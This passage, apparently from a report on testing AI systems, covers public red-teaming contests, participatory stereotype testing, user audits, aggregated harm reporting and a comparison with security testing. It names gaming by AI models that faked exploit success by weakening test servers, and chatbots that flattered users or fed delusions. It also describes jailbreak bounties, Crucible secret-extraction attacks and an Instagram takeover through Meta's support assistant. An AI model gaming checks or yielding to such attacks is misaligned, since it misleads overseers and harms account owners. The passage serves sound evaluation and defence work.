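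Judges used three criteria, set out in AI Village's *Rubric*:

- Significance: does the behaviour break the model card seriously enough to require a change to the card or the model?
- Consistency: have published tests already covered this behaviour, and does the report agree with them?
- Evidence: did the participant choose the questions soundly and ask enough of them?

The event's software also recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide the attempts in which the model behaved well.

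*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants produced 200 reports and earned $7,400. The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, often because they showed only one example of a known type of failure. This frustrated participants, so on the first day the judges introduced $50 payments for interesting single examples and reserved $500 payments for systematic failures. People could then mass-produce jailbreaks for $50 each, and by the end of the day the judges had stopped paying for single jailbreaks. One security engineer had benefited from the $50 payments and was frustrated when single jailbreaks stopped qualifying. The engineer then produced systematic evidence and earned $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid.

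The winner of the prize for best single report showed that OLMo would give legal advice and describe laws that did not exist. The judges considered eight successful prompts too few and asked for 20. The Allen Institute then changed the model card to warn against relying on the model for professional advice. This result was more useful than another jailbreak because it concerned a whole category of ordinary use.

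The higher standard took more time and statistical skill, which would exclude many of the people a public exercise is meant to include. A patient who gets one dangerous reply should be able to report it and leave the repeated testing to the clinic. During the event, the judges discovered that OLMo's safety filter was set more permissively than they expected. It prompted the model to try again and refuse instead of blocking the answer, so participants had been testing a weaker system than the judges intended.

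### When judges disagree about harm

On the second day, the organisers required submissions in English because the judges had difficulty grading other languages. Yet AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* had encouraged people to look for groups missing from existing tests, and gave the Māori as an example. Under the new rule, a participant who found that the model insulted Māori people only in the Māori language could not have submitted the original text as evidence.

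Even judges who understand a conversation may disagree about whether it is harmful. McGregor and colleagues found that whether it was harmful sometimes depended on why the user wanted the information. Laws and customs also differ, so one country may ban a picture of a religious figure that another celebrates.

Weidinger and colleagues partly answer some critics' objection that these judgements are too subjective to be useful. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If they differed by at least two points, a third person read both explanations before giving a rating, and the researchers kept all three ratings. Some disagreements came from unclear instructions, which organisers can fix. For example, it was unclear whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rules. Other disagreements came from differences in what people found harmful.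 Agreement was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The results also depended on who judged the conversations. Members of the targeted group said that 50% of the hate-speech conversations broke the rules, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Group members more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes. Outsiders were more likely to accept a conversation because the model had added a disclaimer.

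At the clinic, a nurse might see nothing wrong with a reply that says "Your counsellor can see you on Tuesday", but a patient whose partner reads their messages would object to it. If the clinic takes a majority vote among three nurses, it will miss that objection. It makes more sense to record the patient's rating and reasons separately and let someone responsible for privacy decide whether to change the reply.

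### Testing for stereotypes about oneself

These results raise the question of whether people who face a prejudice should also be the ones who attack the system. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 South Koreans who had attended universities outside the Seoul area. A derogatory Korean word for these universities, *jibangdae*, implies that their students are less able. The prejudice affects job interviews, friendships and marriage. Many people regard it as a fair judgement of merit, so outsiders can easily overlook it.

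The researchers recruited through two online communities, and 117 people volunteered. Applicants described how the stereotype had affected them and completed a questionnaire about symptoms of trauma. The researchers excluded seven people whose answers suggested a higher risk of harm. Each of the 20 people selected received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours:

- 20 minutes of training on AI bias and red teaming;
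- questionnaires about mood, distress, self-esteem and attitudes to their group;
- 45 minutes of trying to make a familiar chatbot, usually ChatGPT, express prejudice against people like them;
- the same questionnaires again;
- a break with an optional guided meditation;
- an interview and debriefing.

For each attempt, participants saved the conversation, rated its harmfulness, marked the decisive passage and explained their rating. They could adapt general templates or invent their own approach. Of their 82 attempts, they judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 too ambiguous to classify.

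Many participants drew on their own lives. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in some neighbourhoods wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, and used that situation in an attack. Participants believed that outsiders could not have asked such searching questions. They may be right, but the study cannot show that lived experience produced more harmful outputs, because it had no outsiders for comparison and the participants judged their own success.

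Weidinger and colleagues did make that comparison and found no significant difference in success between attackers from the targeted group and other attackers. Their study concerned race and gender, though, and outsiders probably know racial and gender stereotypes better than a local prejudice about universities.

There is better evidence that lived experience helps people recognise different kinds of harm. Kim and colleagues identified seven types of harmful behaviour from the participants' notes. These ranged from obvious ones, such as offering to make an insult harsher, to subtle ones, such as presenting discrimination as a fact of life and advising graduates to overcome it on their own. An outsider might well consider that advice realistic. Outsiders did not rate the same responses, but the pattern fits what happened when group members judged conversations for Google DeepMind. So far,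 affected people seem to contribute more by judging a system's responses than by trying to provoke harmful ones.

### The cost to testers

The table shows how participants changed between the two sets of questionnaires. The effect size is the average change divided by how much the change varied between people. Researchers conventionally call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Change after the task | Effect size |
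|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative mood | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Regard for their own group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | – |
| Positive mood | No significant change | – |

Five of the 20 participants had reactions that led the researchers to recommend follow-up support. These included a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Several took the chatbot's words as a summary of what society secretly thinks. "It feels like the whole world is speaking to me," one said. Even a participant whose attacks all failed felt ashamed of having repeatedly invited the chatbot to call them inferior.

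Yet 14 participants wanted more than 45 minutes, and most were willing to take part again. They said they felt proud of their skill and felt they were protecting others, and some said they would trust chatbots less in future. They reported these benefits in interviews immediately afterwards, when people may want to believe that a painful task was worthwhile.

The study could not show how long the distress or the benefits lasted. Without a comparison group, it also could not separate the effect of reading insults about oneself from the effect of reading hostile material in general. The researchers had screened out the people who seemed most at risk and monitored the rest, so a session without those precautions could do more harm. The sample of 20 participants was also too small to rule out harm to personal self-esteem.

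Kim and colleagues suggest telling testers beforehand that a chatbot's output is not an opinion poll, and counting a safe response as a useful result so that testers can succeed without being insulted. They also recommend limiting testers' exposure to harmful output and offering support during and after the session.

Alternatively, affected people could choose which harms to test for and judge a limited number of conversations, while outsiders or software carry out most of the attacks. The affected people would still read some hostile text, but would not have to draw on their own memories to provoke it. Nobody seems to have compared this arrangement with the KAIST one. For the clinic, it would mean asking the domestic-abuse adviser, never a survivor, to play the controlling partner.

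Payment is a related problem. The 2023 prizes, split equally, would have been worth about $6 per contestant. That may be acceptable for a voluntary contest at a convention, but it is a poor way to pay people for reliving discrimination. Paying only for successful attacks also rewards testers for continuing when they are upset and for concentrating on failures that are easy to produce. Weidinger and colleagues paid testers for their time, at or above a local living wage, partly to avoid encouraging them to rush.

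### Whether anything changes

The most serious objection is that organisations may collect accounts of people's painful experiences and then ignore them. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) observes that harms such as misgendering and cultural erasure rarely become a formal part of red teaming, and that existing frameworks lack clear ways to include the views of affected users. Even a session that recruits the right people can therefore lose their findings if the scoring form has no category for what they noticed.

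The 2024 event had a good safeguard against this. The developer's representatives attended in person and paid for reports that justified a change to the documentation. Participants could also appeal to the organisers. But changing a model card is much easier than changing a model, and a warning about legal advice helps only the people who read it.

Microsoft is now trying a longer-term arrangement, the External Red Team Alliance, which it announced in July 2026 in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. Through the alliance, Microsoft has funded independent AI safety research at 18 university labs on six continents. It is also building a network of outside specialists who can join its red team when a test requires knowledge of a particular language, culture or type of attack.

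Emily Tseng's lab at the University of Washington received a $25,000 gift through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative (Pistorius, 2026). The lab studies how technologies become part of people's relationships, so it is well placed to think of someone like the controlling partner. A group that works on the longer-term risks of highly capable language models received a gift of the same size (NYU, 2026).

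The gifts are unrestricted, so the labs can choose their own questions, including ones that Microsoft would not have asked. But Microsoft selects the experts who make up the alliance, and patients and other ordinary users have no defined role. The announcement also does not commit Microsoft to publishing or acting on the experts' findings. It is too early to know what the alliance will change.

Before it recruits anyone, the clinic could promise to enter every confirmed failure in its risk register, with an owner and a date, and to tell the testers within a month what it has fixed and what it has decided not to fix. The clinic should not ask patients to spend a Saturday testing the system if the supplier will not agree to look at the results.

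## User audits and reports after release

An organised attack session lasts a few hours or days and covers the harms its organisers chose. After release, people use the system for months, often for purposes nobody planned, and some notice failures that earlier tests missed. They can investigate a failure themselves, which is called a user audit, or report it and leave someone else to look for a pattern.

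### Weaknesses that appear only in use

Some failures are too rare for a test to find. Suppose the clinic's assistant ignores the second half of one message in 50,000. A clinic that receives 200 messages each working day would see this about once a year, and might well blame the patient. If the supplier has 500 such clinics, the failure happens about ten times a week, but only someone who collects reports from all of them could tell that the cases share one fault.

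Other failures depend on who reads the reply, as when a harmless-looking message about a counselling appointment reaches a patient's partner. Some develop only over long conversations. A chatbot can agree with a user's strange belief a little more each day without any single reply looking alarming. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) cites accounts of severe mental-health crises, many of which had developed over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Finally, the developer may change the model after testing ends, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update that flattered users.

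### One user audit, step by step

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WeAudit*, built a website that guides people through an audit of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from text. One participant, a student from Pakistan, found a problem that shows why the steps matter:

1. **Explore.** The user tries some prompts. The site offers examples from expert audits, each with an explanation of the harm. The student looked at images of "Pakistani people" and saw nothing wrong.
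2. **Inspect.** The site can show the results of two prompts side by side. Next to the images of "Indian people", those of "Pakistani people" were clearly of worse quality.
3. **Reflect.** The user considers who could be hurt. The student thought the difference was unfair to people from Pakistan.
4. **Report.** The user fills in a form and can highlight the most relevant images.
5. **Discuss.** Other users comment on the report in a forum, where they may add evidence or disagree.
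6. **Verify.** Other people judge whether the report is clear and whether they understand why its writer considers the output harmful.

The form asks what the user saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the images would look like with the problem fixed. The last answer often clarifies what the user objected to, so it is useful even if nobody adopts the suggestion. Users also choose labels for the type of harm and the groups affected, and can tick a box if the problem concerns their own identity or people they know.

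A nurse could use the same steps to test a suspicion that the clinic's assistant underrates the urgency of messages in imperfect English. On a test copy, the nurse would describe the same chest pain in fluent and in broken English, and submit each version ten times because the model may answer differently each time. A usable report might be: "The assistant filed the broken-English version as routine seven times out of ten, and the fluent version once. Patients who write in a second language could wait hours for urgent help." If the wording made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in 50. WeAudit's form has no question about whether a difference recurred on a second attempt, and it should probably include one.

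### What practitioners could use

Deng and colleagues tested the site with 45 students from two classes at one US university. After a short introduction, the students spent 40 minutes auditing and could use the forum for three more weeks. They wrote 164 reports, trying an average of five sets of prompts for each one. In almost three-quarters of the reports, students compared prompts instead of describing a single result. The researchers then paid 84 online workers to verify the reports and showed the results to ten practitioners who evaluate generative AI in industry.

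The practitioners valued the explanations of why an output was harmful and to whom, which ordinary preference ratings leave out. One said the box about personal relevance would help the team give more weight to affected people without collecting detailed data about them. Several would prioritise reports that surprised other users. One explained that such an output could attract media attention if someone posted it online. Prioritising surprise may therefore favour embarrassing problems over serious ones. Some also wanted users to rate severity.

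Dozens of reports were hard to interpret. Deng and colleagues suspect this was partly because the form did not ask what the images were for. The students also concentrated on familiar topics, with race and gender making up 69% of their labels for affected groups. Those who viewed more of the expert examples reported more problems per prompt, but often submitted close variations on what they had just seen.

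More seriously, verification by majority vote would have discarded a few reports of harm that the whole research team understood. On average, about 80% of the online workers understood why a report's writer saw harm, but for these reports most workers did not, perhaps because few of them belonged to the group concerned.

The study had no comparison group using an ordinary interface, so it is unclear how much the site helped. The practitioners were also imagining how they might use reports about somebody else's product, and nobody followed a report through to a repair.

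### Problems that users overlook

An audit depends on people noticing that something is wrong, which is harder once they trust the system. In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) invited 21 people to three workshops on auditing a search engine. Participants first searched for "famous doctor" with software that matched keywords, and got poor results. They then tried a neural network that took account of meaning and found its results much better, although they noticed that it listed mostly dead European men. That list had a perfect score on a standard measure of ranking quality, so the participants had found a problem that the measure missed.

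In the last task, participants used the better system to search for "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller. The researchers had added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to Helen Keaney's entry, which raised her biography from 17th place into the top five. Participants saw only those five results and knew they were taking part in an audit, but they still accepted the list until the organisers had prompted them several times to look more closely.

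Rezk and colleagues attribute this to the trust that participants had developed in the system. That is plausible, but everyone who saw the manipulated list had already used the better system, and the task came at the end of a two-and-a-half-hour workshop. Keaney's biography was also a fairly plausible result, since it already ranked 17th. The workshops do show that an organiser should plant a known fault in an audit, as with the fake drafts for nurses. If nobody finds it, a lack of complaints about other problems is little evidence that there are none.

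Users may also overlook a stereotype because they believe it. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026), AI agents played people of different races, genders and political views and made everyday decisions. Then 500 US adults compared pairs of biased results and chose which deserved review. In one case, agents playing women were more likely than those playing men to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women seem scared, but another thought "it definitely fits that a woman would choose to use the siren".

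When different participants saw the same pair, they agreed 52.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Their combined choices still clearly separated 70 of the 306 cases from the average, compared with about 17 expected by chance. A company could use a ranking based on such choices to decide what to examine first, but a low rank is not evidence that a case is harmless.

### Auditing real conversations

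Many chatbots now adapt to each user's history and preferences, so an auditor with a new account may never see what a long-standing user sees. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) argues that many audits rest on three faulty assumptions about harm: that auditors can specify it without observing real use, that members of a demographic group experience it in the same way, and that it stays the same over time. For example, a user may at first enjoy recommendations for food from their own culture but later feel that the system has reduced them to a stereotype.

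Cha objects to relying on personalised systems to learn what each user finds harmful, because users from minority groups would have to correct the system more often and disclose more about themselves to get the same quality of service. This is a good objection, but Cha's own proposal to audit real conversations has a similar difficulty, because somebody has to read them and those that most need an audit are often the most private.

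*MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution by letting users choose which conversations to contribute. Its browser extension has a short form where users describe a ChatGPT conversation, its purpose and how it went, rate it from 1 to 5, and add a link that the software uses to retrieve the full text. Users can later delete their submissions. A community can host the system itself and change the questions.

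In a two-week trial, 26 students at one US university sent 206 reports, of which the researchers could analyse 194. The researchers used the students' comments and ratings to decide whether each conversation had achieved its purpose, and classed 45 (23%) as failures, even though the average rating was 4.19. One student asked 16 follow-up questions and gave a rating of 4, but noted that the answers were wrong about 10% of the time, which neither the rating nor the length of the conversation would have revealed.

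Conversations with follow-up questions failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for single exchanges. Long conversations in a company's logs therefore don't necessarily mean that users are engaged and satisfied. But the figures don't show that length causes failure, because users may ask follow-up questions because the first answer was bad.

The 23% is not ChatGPT's failure rate either, because the students chose conversations they thought were worth reflecting on and the researchers had told them not to submit sensitive ones. This precaution was sensible, but it excluded many of the conversations that worry Cha. Users also cannot report errors they don't notice. The students may have noticed only some of the factual errors, which could explain why these received higher ratings than misunderstandings (3.57 and 2.80 on average).

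Communities may also have their own idea of what counts as an error. Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, held four workshops with 22 public-school teachers in Hawai'i. In the paper's example, ChatGPT describes how Hawaiians first welcomed Captain Cook and how tensions later led to his death, but omits his attempt to kidnap a ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought. Such an answer can mislead a class even if every sentence in it is true. The teachers wanted tools that would trace where knowledge came from, which is important in Hawaiian culture. Zhao and colleagues argue that members of a community should share the work of auditing. That could also spare overworked teachers from checking everything alone.

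### How single reports become evidence of a pattern

Most people who have a bad experience with an AI system will not conduct an audit, but some will send a short report. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* proposes that people report their own experiences of a particular system, that an administrator combine the reports over time, and that certain results lead to action. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a regulator. A developer can fix problems directly but may withhold the findings, while an outsider can publish the findings but usually has less data and less secure funding.

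Two US databases show why combining reports matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Academics have found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from them. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) is designed to detect side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, so a single report matters less than the total.

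*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) explains how to draw such conclusions from reports alone. Suppose 20% of the clinic's patients write in a second language, but they send 50% of the reports about misfiled messages, which is 2.5 times their share of the patients. They may be more willing to report, so the clinic has to assume a limit on this, for example that they send at most 1.25 times as many reports per real failure as patients in general. Under that assumption, their risk of a misfiled message is at least 2.5 ÷ 1.25, or twice the average.

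**False reports** make it hard to estimate how many people suffered a failure. Let *t* be the share of affected people who report it, *f* the share of unaffected people who report one by mistake or to cause trouble, and *r* the number of reports per person. The share of people affected, *h*, is then:

*h* = (*r* − *f*) ÷ (*t* − *f*)

If 1,000 patients send 11 reports, *r* is 1.1%. The answer depends heavily on assumptions that the reports themselves cannot confirm:

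| Affected people who report (*t*) | Unaffected people who report (*f*) | Estimated share affected (*h*) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 6.3% |

When failures are rare, most reports can be false even if people rarely report a failure that didn't happen. The clinic should therefore check some of the reports against the original messages before estimating anything from them.

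Duplicate reports make the evidence of a problem look stronger than it is. Suppose a fifth of patients write in a second language and all patients are equally likely to report. The chance that second-language patients send at least ten of the first 20 reports is about 0.3%. But if they send exactly ten and one patient sent six of those, only five of the 15 separate reporters are from the group, and a result at least that high would occur by chance 16% of the time. Removing repeat reports from one account is easy. It is harder to recognise 50 people who all complained after reading the same post, or an organised campaign to discredit a product.

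**An unknown number of users** can make the reports almost impossible to interpret, just as a count of misfiled messages means little without the number handled. Comparing groups requires only each group's share of users, not the total. If second-language writers are really 40% of the clinic's patients, their half of the reports is only 1.25 times their share, which the assumed willingness to report could fully explain. The clinic can count its patients, but an outsider who collects reports about a public chatbot usually has to guess who uses it.

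### When to raise the alarm

An administrator who checks for a pattern after every report is more likely to find one by chance than one who checks only once. One of the methods in Dai and colleagues' 2025 paper controls this risk by treating the reports as a series of bets. For each group, the administrator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the group is over-represented by more than a chosen factor. Reports from the group increase the stake, and other reports reduce it. If the group is not over-represented to that extent, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the probability that the stake ever reaches 290 is at most 1 in 290. With 29 groups and an alarm whenever a stake reaches 290, the chance of any false alarm is at most 29/290, or 10%, however often the administrator checks.

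The researchers tried this on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They tested whether any group accounted for more than twice its expected share of reports. The method flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 in early May, after 241 reports, when regulators were only just extending the vaccine to younger teenagers. Later medical studies confirmed that young men were most at risk.

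This is encouraging because a few dozen reports were enough to identify the group. But the researchers already knew which side effect to look for, which doctors had learned from individual cases in 2021. Vaccination records also gave them a good estimate of who had received the vaccine. The method detects a problem in a large group sooner than an equally severe problem in a small one, so a minority may wait longer for an alarm.

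### Incident databases, flaw disclosure and bounties

Other reporting channels already exist, and they answer different questions.

| Channel | What it collects | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incident database | Mostly news events involving any AI system | Harms that no journalist covered, and how common a problem is |
| Flaw disclosure | Detailed reports that help a developer reproduce a flaw | Patterns that no single report can prove |
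| Bounty | Flaws that qualify for payment under the sponsor's rules | Ordinary harms outside those rules |
| Aggregated reporting | Many people's experiences of one system | People who do not report, and problems in small groups |

In 2021 Twitter offered a bounty for finding harmful bias in the software that cropped its images. Most bounties and disclosure schemes resolve one report at a time. But a good disclosure form could also supply reports to a system that aggregates them, so a company would not need to build the two separately.

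### People who do not report

Every method in this section depends on someone recognising a problem and reporting it. Patients who don't know that their clinic uses an AI system cannot report that it failed. Patients whom the system wrongly reassures may become too ill to complain. Someone whose chatbot has confirmed a delusion may be delighted with it. It therefore makes sense to accept reports from relatives and friends as well, an option included in Dai and colleagues' 2026 paper.

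Children may not know that they can report a problem, or may fear that an adult will take the chatbot away, but they can contribute a great deal if asked. In workshops for *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (Solyst, Peng and colleagues, 2025), 17 teenagers looked for faults in an image generator and two search tools, drawing on their hobbies, identities and knowledge of trends that adults might not recognise. Most were girls with some computing experience, so the workshops show what interested teenagers can find, but not how many others would report a problem on their own.

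Some of the most serious alleged harms became public through grieving families and the courts. Solyst and colleagues mention a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024, and whose mother learned only afterwards about his harmful conversations with a chatbot. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

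These are allegations, and a handful of lawsuits cannot show how common such harms are. Lawsuits also come late, and are more likely when the injury is severe and someone is able to pursue a claim. But a court can order a company to produce internal records, which users cannot obtain through a reporting form.

The clinic can survey patients instead of waiting for complaints. Suppose it has received ten genuine reports and then telephones 200 randomly chosen patients. Eight have had a problem, but only two of them reported it. If a quarter of problems lead to a report, ten reports represent about 40 problems. However, eight people are too few for a precise estimate. The true reporting rate could plausibly be from 3% to 65%, so the ten reports could represent as few as 15 problems or more than 300.

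## Comparison with technical security testing

Suppose the clinic's supplier has money for one more week of testing and could pay either a penetration tester to attack the assistant or a researcher to sit with nurses and patients. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on the same AI system, so the supplier has to decide based on how each one works and a few well-documented cases.

### The same questions for both

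| Question | Technical security testing | Human-centred methods |
|---|---|---|
| What can it observe? | Code, permissions and the model's response to hostile input | What people understand, decide and do, and the pressures on them |
| What skill does it take? | Programming and knowledge of attacks | Interviewing, designing tests and knowledge of the setting |
| What access does it need? | A test copy, and ideally the source code | Users, staff or affected people who are willing to talk |
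| What costs most? | Specialists' time and computing | Researchers' and participants' time |
| Can the team repeat it? | Software can rerun the same attack on every new version | The team needs new participants, because the first ones have learned from the test |
| What is a false alarm? | A reported flaw that nobody can exploit | A worry or mistake that would not arise in real use |
| What counts as proof? | An attack that works on an ordinary installation | Enough people making the same mistake in realistic conditions |

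Human-centred methods often need less cooperation from the system's owner. Michael and Roesner studied their five commercial agents by using them, and found that ChatGPT's agent mode gave them no way to set permission rules for its remote browser. But without the source code, they could not examine how any of the five agents stored its rules, and they had to infer how each agent enforced them from the results of tasks and, for Claude, from logs of the tools it called.

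The gap in effort between technical security testing and human-centred testing is growing. heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities* describes a 2024 audit of the programming language PHP, in which specialists worked for almost two months and found 27 vulnerabilities. AI models now do some of this work. A researcher at the security firm Searchlight Cyber found a serious flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The idea came from a prompt OpenAI had published after using it on a mathematical problem. Two other firms independently reproduced the whole attack within days, so the finding was also easy to check.

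Observing a nurse at work cannot be sped up. If technical tests keep getting cheaper, the supplier can run them on every new version and should arguably spend more of its remaining budget on human-centred methods.

Both kinds of testing can prove that a weakness exists, but human-centred testing makes it harder to measure how often the weakness occurs. One message that makes the assistant leak a test result proves that the leak exists. If 6 of 20 nurses approve a planted draft, that also proves a weakness, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. A script can send another thousand messages overnight to estimate the leak rate more precisely, while the researcher would have to find more nurses to narrow that range.

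### Two flaws that no user could have noticed

PHP runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that let an attacker without a password run code on a server. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports a severity of 9.2 out of 10 for each flaw.

*What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) explains how the first vulnerability worked. PHP limits how much memory each request to a website may use. When a request went over the limit, PHP stopped mid-operation, which could leave data half built. Its clean-up code then processed that data as if it were complete. An attacker could choose when memory ran out by adjusting the structure of a form sent to the site. The fix lets PHP finish the current operation before it reports the error. The maintainers had to change 390 files because so much of PHP's code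 relied on the old behaviour.

Interviews, think-aloud tests and stakeholder workshops would not have found this flaw. If the clinic's website ran on PHP, patients and receptionists could have booked appointments through it for years without seeing anything wrong. Only someone examining the code or attacking it could have found the flaw.

People had nearly found it twice before. *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* (2026), by Calif, the security firm that reported the first flaw, recounts that someone told the PHP project in 2020 that very long inputs could use up the memory and leave temporary files behind. The problem seemed harmless. The 2024 auditors came across it too, but nobody proved an attacker could exploit it, so it went unfixed.

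Other teams had audited PHP with AI before Calif started, and Calif did not expect to find anything critical. It found a critical flaw within days by asking about a related one that a researcher had discovered in 2004. OpenAI, which funded the audit and supplied the model, presented the discovery as proof that AI can find such flaws before criminals do. Constantin reports that Calif thought its knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the model. Each company had a commercial interest in its own explanation, but the failure of the earlier AI audits supports Calif's.

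The technical work in 2024 was good enough to find the problem, but the rule for deciding what to fix was flawed, and no scan of the code could have revealed that flaw. Someone who interviewed the maintainers about reports they had set aside as harmless might have noticed it, although there would have been many such reports and little reason to pick this one.

Waiting for proof does save maintainers time. In the hours after the release, people published thousands of supposed exploits for the PHP flaws. Taylor (2026) writes in *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability* that they did not work against an ordinary copy of PHP. Many of the people who published them had asked an AI model for an exploit, and in some cases the model had added a severe weakness to the test server and attacked that instead. A maintainer who accepted every such script as proof would waste days.

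These failures did not show that the flaw was hard to exploit, though. Daubois writes that the people who reported it had already demonstrated it on a server with PHP's default memory limit. A failed exploit is mainly evidence about that exploit. Somebody other than the author should run the attack on an unmodified system. The same rule makes sense for tests with people, since simplifying the approval screen for an experiment may lead people to make mistakes that the real screen would prevent, or hide mistakes that it causes.

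Technical testing, conversely, misses problems in how people work and use the system. After installing the PHP fixes, the clinic would still have an hourly target that makes nurses rush, and the assistant would still send a correct reply to a phone that the wrong person is holding.

### What the Crucible data compare

The largest dataset comparing manual and automated testing comes from Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking language models. In most challenges, the user tries to extract a secret that the model has instructions to protect, and the software confirms each success. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges over 400 days. Users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for users who worked entirely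 by hand.

Two challenges show how automated and human attacks differ in style. In one, a chatbot had access to a database with a hidden table called "concessions". An automated attack failed 613 times. Its 614th request misspelled the name as "confessions", and the chatbot printed the table's contents while refusing to help. In the other challenge, a person got the secret on the twelfth try by asking for only the answer to a riddle.

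It is tempting to conclude that software makes a better tester than a person, but several features of the data get in the way.

Users chose their own method, and someone who writes a program to attack a chatbot is probably more skilled and determined than someone who types a few prompts and leaves. Mulla and colleagues' method of classifying sessions increases this difference between the groups. They labelled sessions with 10 or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated, then used software and AI models to classify the rest, so casual visitors ended up almost entirely in the manual group.

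**Automated sessions also made many more attempts**, averaging 472.5 against 8 for manual sessions. If every attempt by either method had a 0.2% chance of success, a session of 472 attempts would have a 61% chance of at least one success, and a session of eight would have a 1.6% chance. Persistence is a real advantage of automation, and an attacker would have it too, but a higher success rate per session does not mean that the automated prompts were better.

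The automated group comprised 347 cases in which a user automated at least part of a challenge, and 187 of these also involved manual sessions. For example, a user who learned by hand how a chatbot refused requests and then wrote a program to exploit that counted as automated. Including these hybrid cases lowered the headline success rate for automation, because they succeeded less often (63.1%) than purely automated attempts (76.9%). That difference is somewhat at odds with Mulla and colleagues' advice to combine human creativity with automation, although users may have combined the two mostly on challenges where one method had already failed.

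Automation had the higher success rate in 25 of the 30 challenges, so differences in difficulty between challenges do not explain its overall lead. However, many challenges had only a few automated users.

The abstract also reports a result that favours people, with successful manual solutions 5.2 times faster. The medians in the text are 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, a ratio of 7.7. Either ratio is weak evidence about speed, because people don't usually write a program for a puzzle they can solve in 90 seconds. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

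Success rates also depend heavily on what a study counts. In the Crucible data alone, 2% of individual attempts succeeded, users solved 49% of the challenges they tried, 59% of users solved at least one challenge, and at least seven people solved every challenge. A study that reports whether anyone in a crowd of hundreds broke a defence will make people look far more successful than a program that had one run with a limited number of attempts. A fair comparison has to give people and programs the same budget and count the same thing for both.

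The study's design cannot compare human-centred methods with technical testing, because both groups were attackers. A person who types prompts into Crucible is doing technical security testing by hand. Nobody in the study was using AI for everyday work, as a nurse might during a shift, and nobody had to decide what would count as harm, because each challenge came with a fixed goal. Mulla and colleagues work for Dreadnode, the security-testing company that built Crucible, so they have an interest in showing that automated attacks matter.

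The data do support the narrower conclusion that it makes sense to automate the search for a failure once somebody has defined it in a way software can recognise. At the clinic, a person would probably still have to come up with the scenario of the controlling partner. A tester playing that partner might then send 20 questions about appointments, while a script could send 500 and flag every reply that contains a date.

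### The Instagram accounts

Krebs on Security (2026) reported on 1 June that attackers had briefly taken over Instagram accounts, including those of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force. Instructions were circulating on Telegram. An attacker connected through a computer that seemed to be near the owner's home town, asked to reset the password, chose to chat with Meta's AI support assistant and told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a code to that address, and the attacker used the code to set a new password. The attackers said the method failed on accounts that required a second login step, such as a code sent by text message.

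The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. Meta told users in its *Notice of security incident* (2026) that their accounts had been exposed between 17 April and 31 May. The total may be too high because some of the people who reset a password this way could have been the real owners, a point Meta made about its count for Nebraska.

Accounts of the cause differ, and the cause affects which tests would have found the problem. A threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security compared the assistant to human support staff, whom a con artist can talk into giving access to someone else's account. If that was the cause, testers skilled in persuasion would have been the right people to find it. The software developer Willison (2026) thought the attack hardly counted as prompt injection, because the attacker had simply asked, and blamed the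 decision to let a chatbot complete the whole recovery process. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, states that the assistant "functioned as intended" and that a bug in separate code kept the system from checking that the email address belonged to the account.

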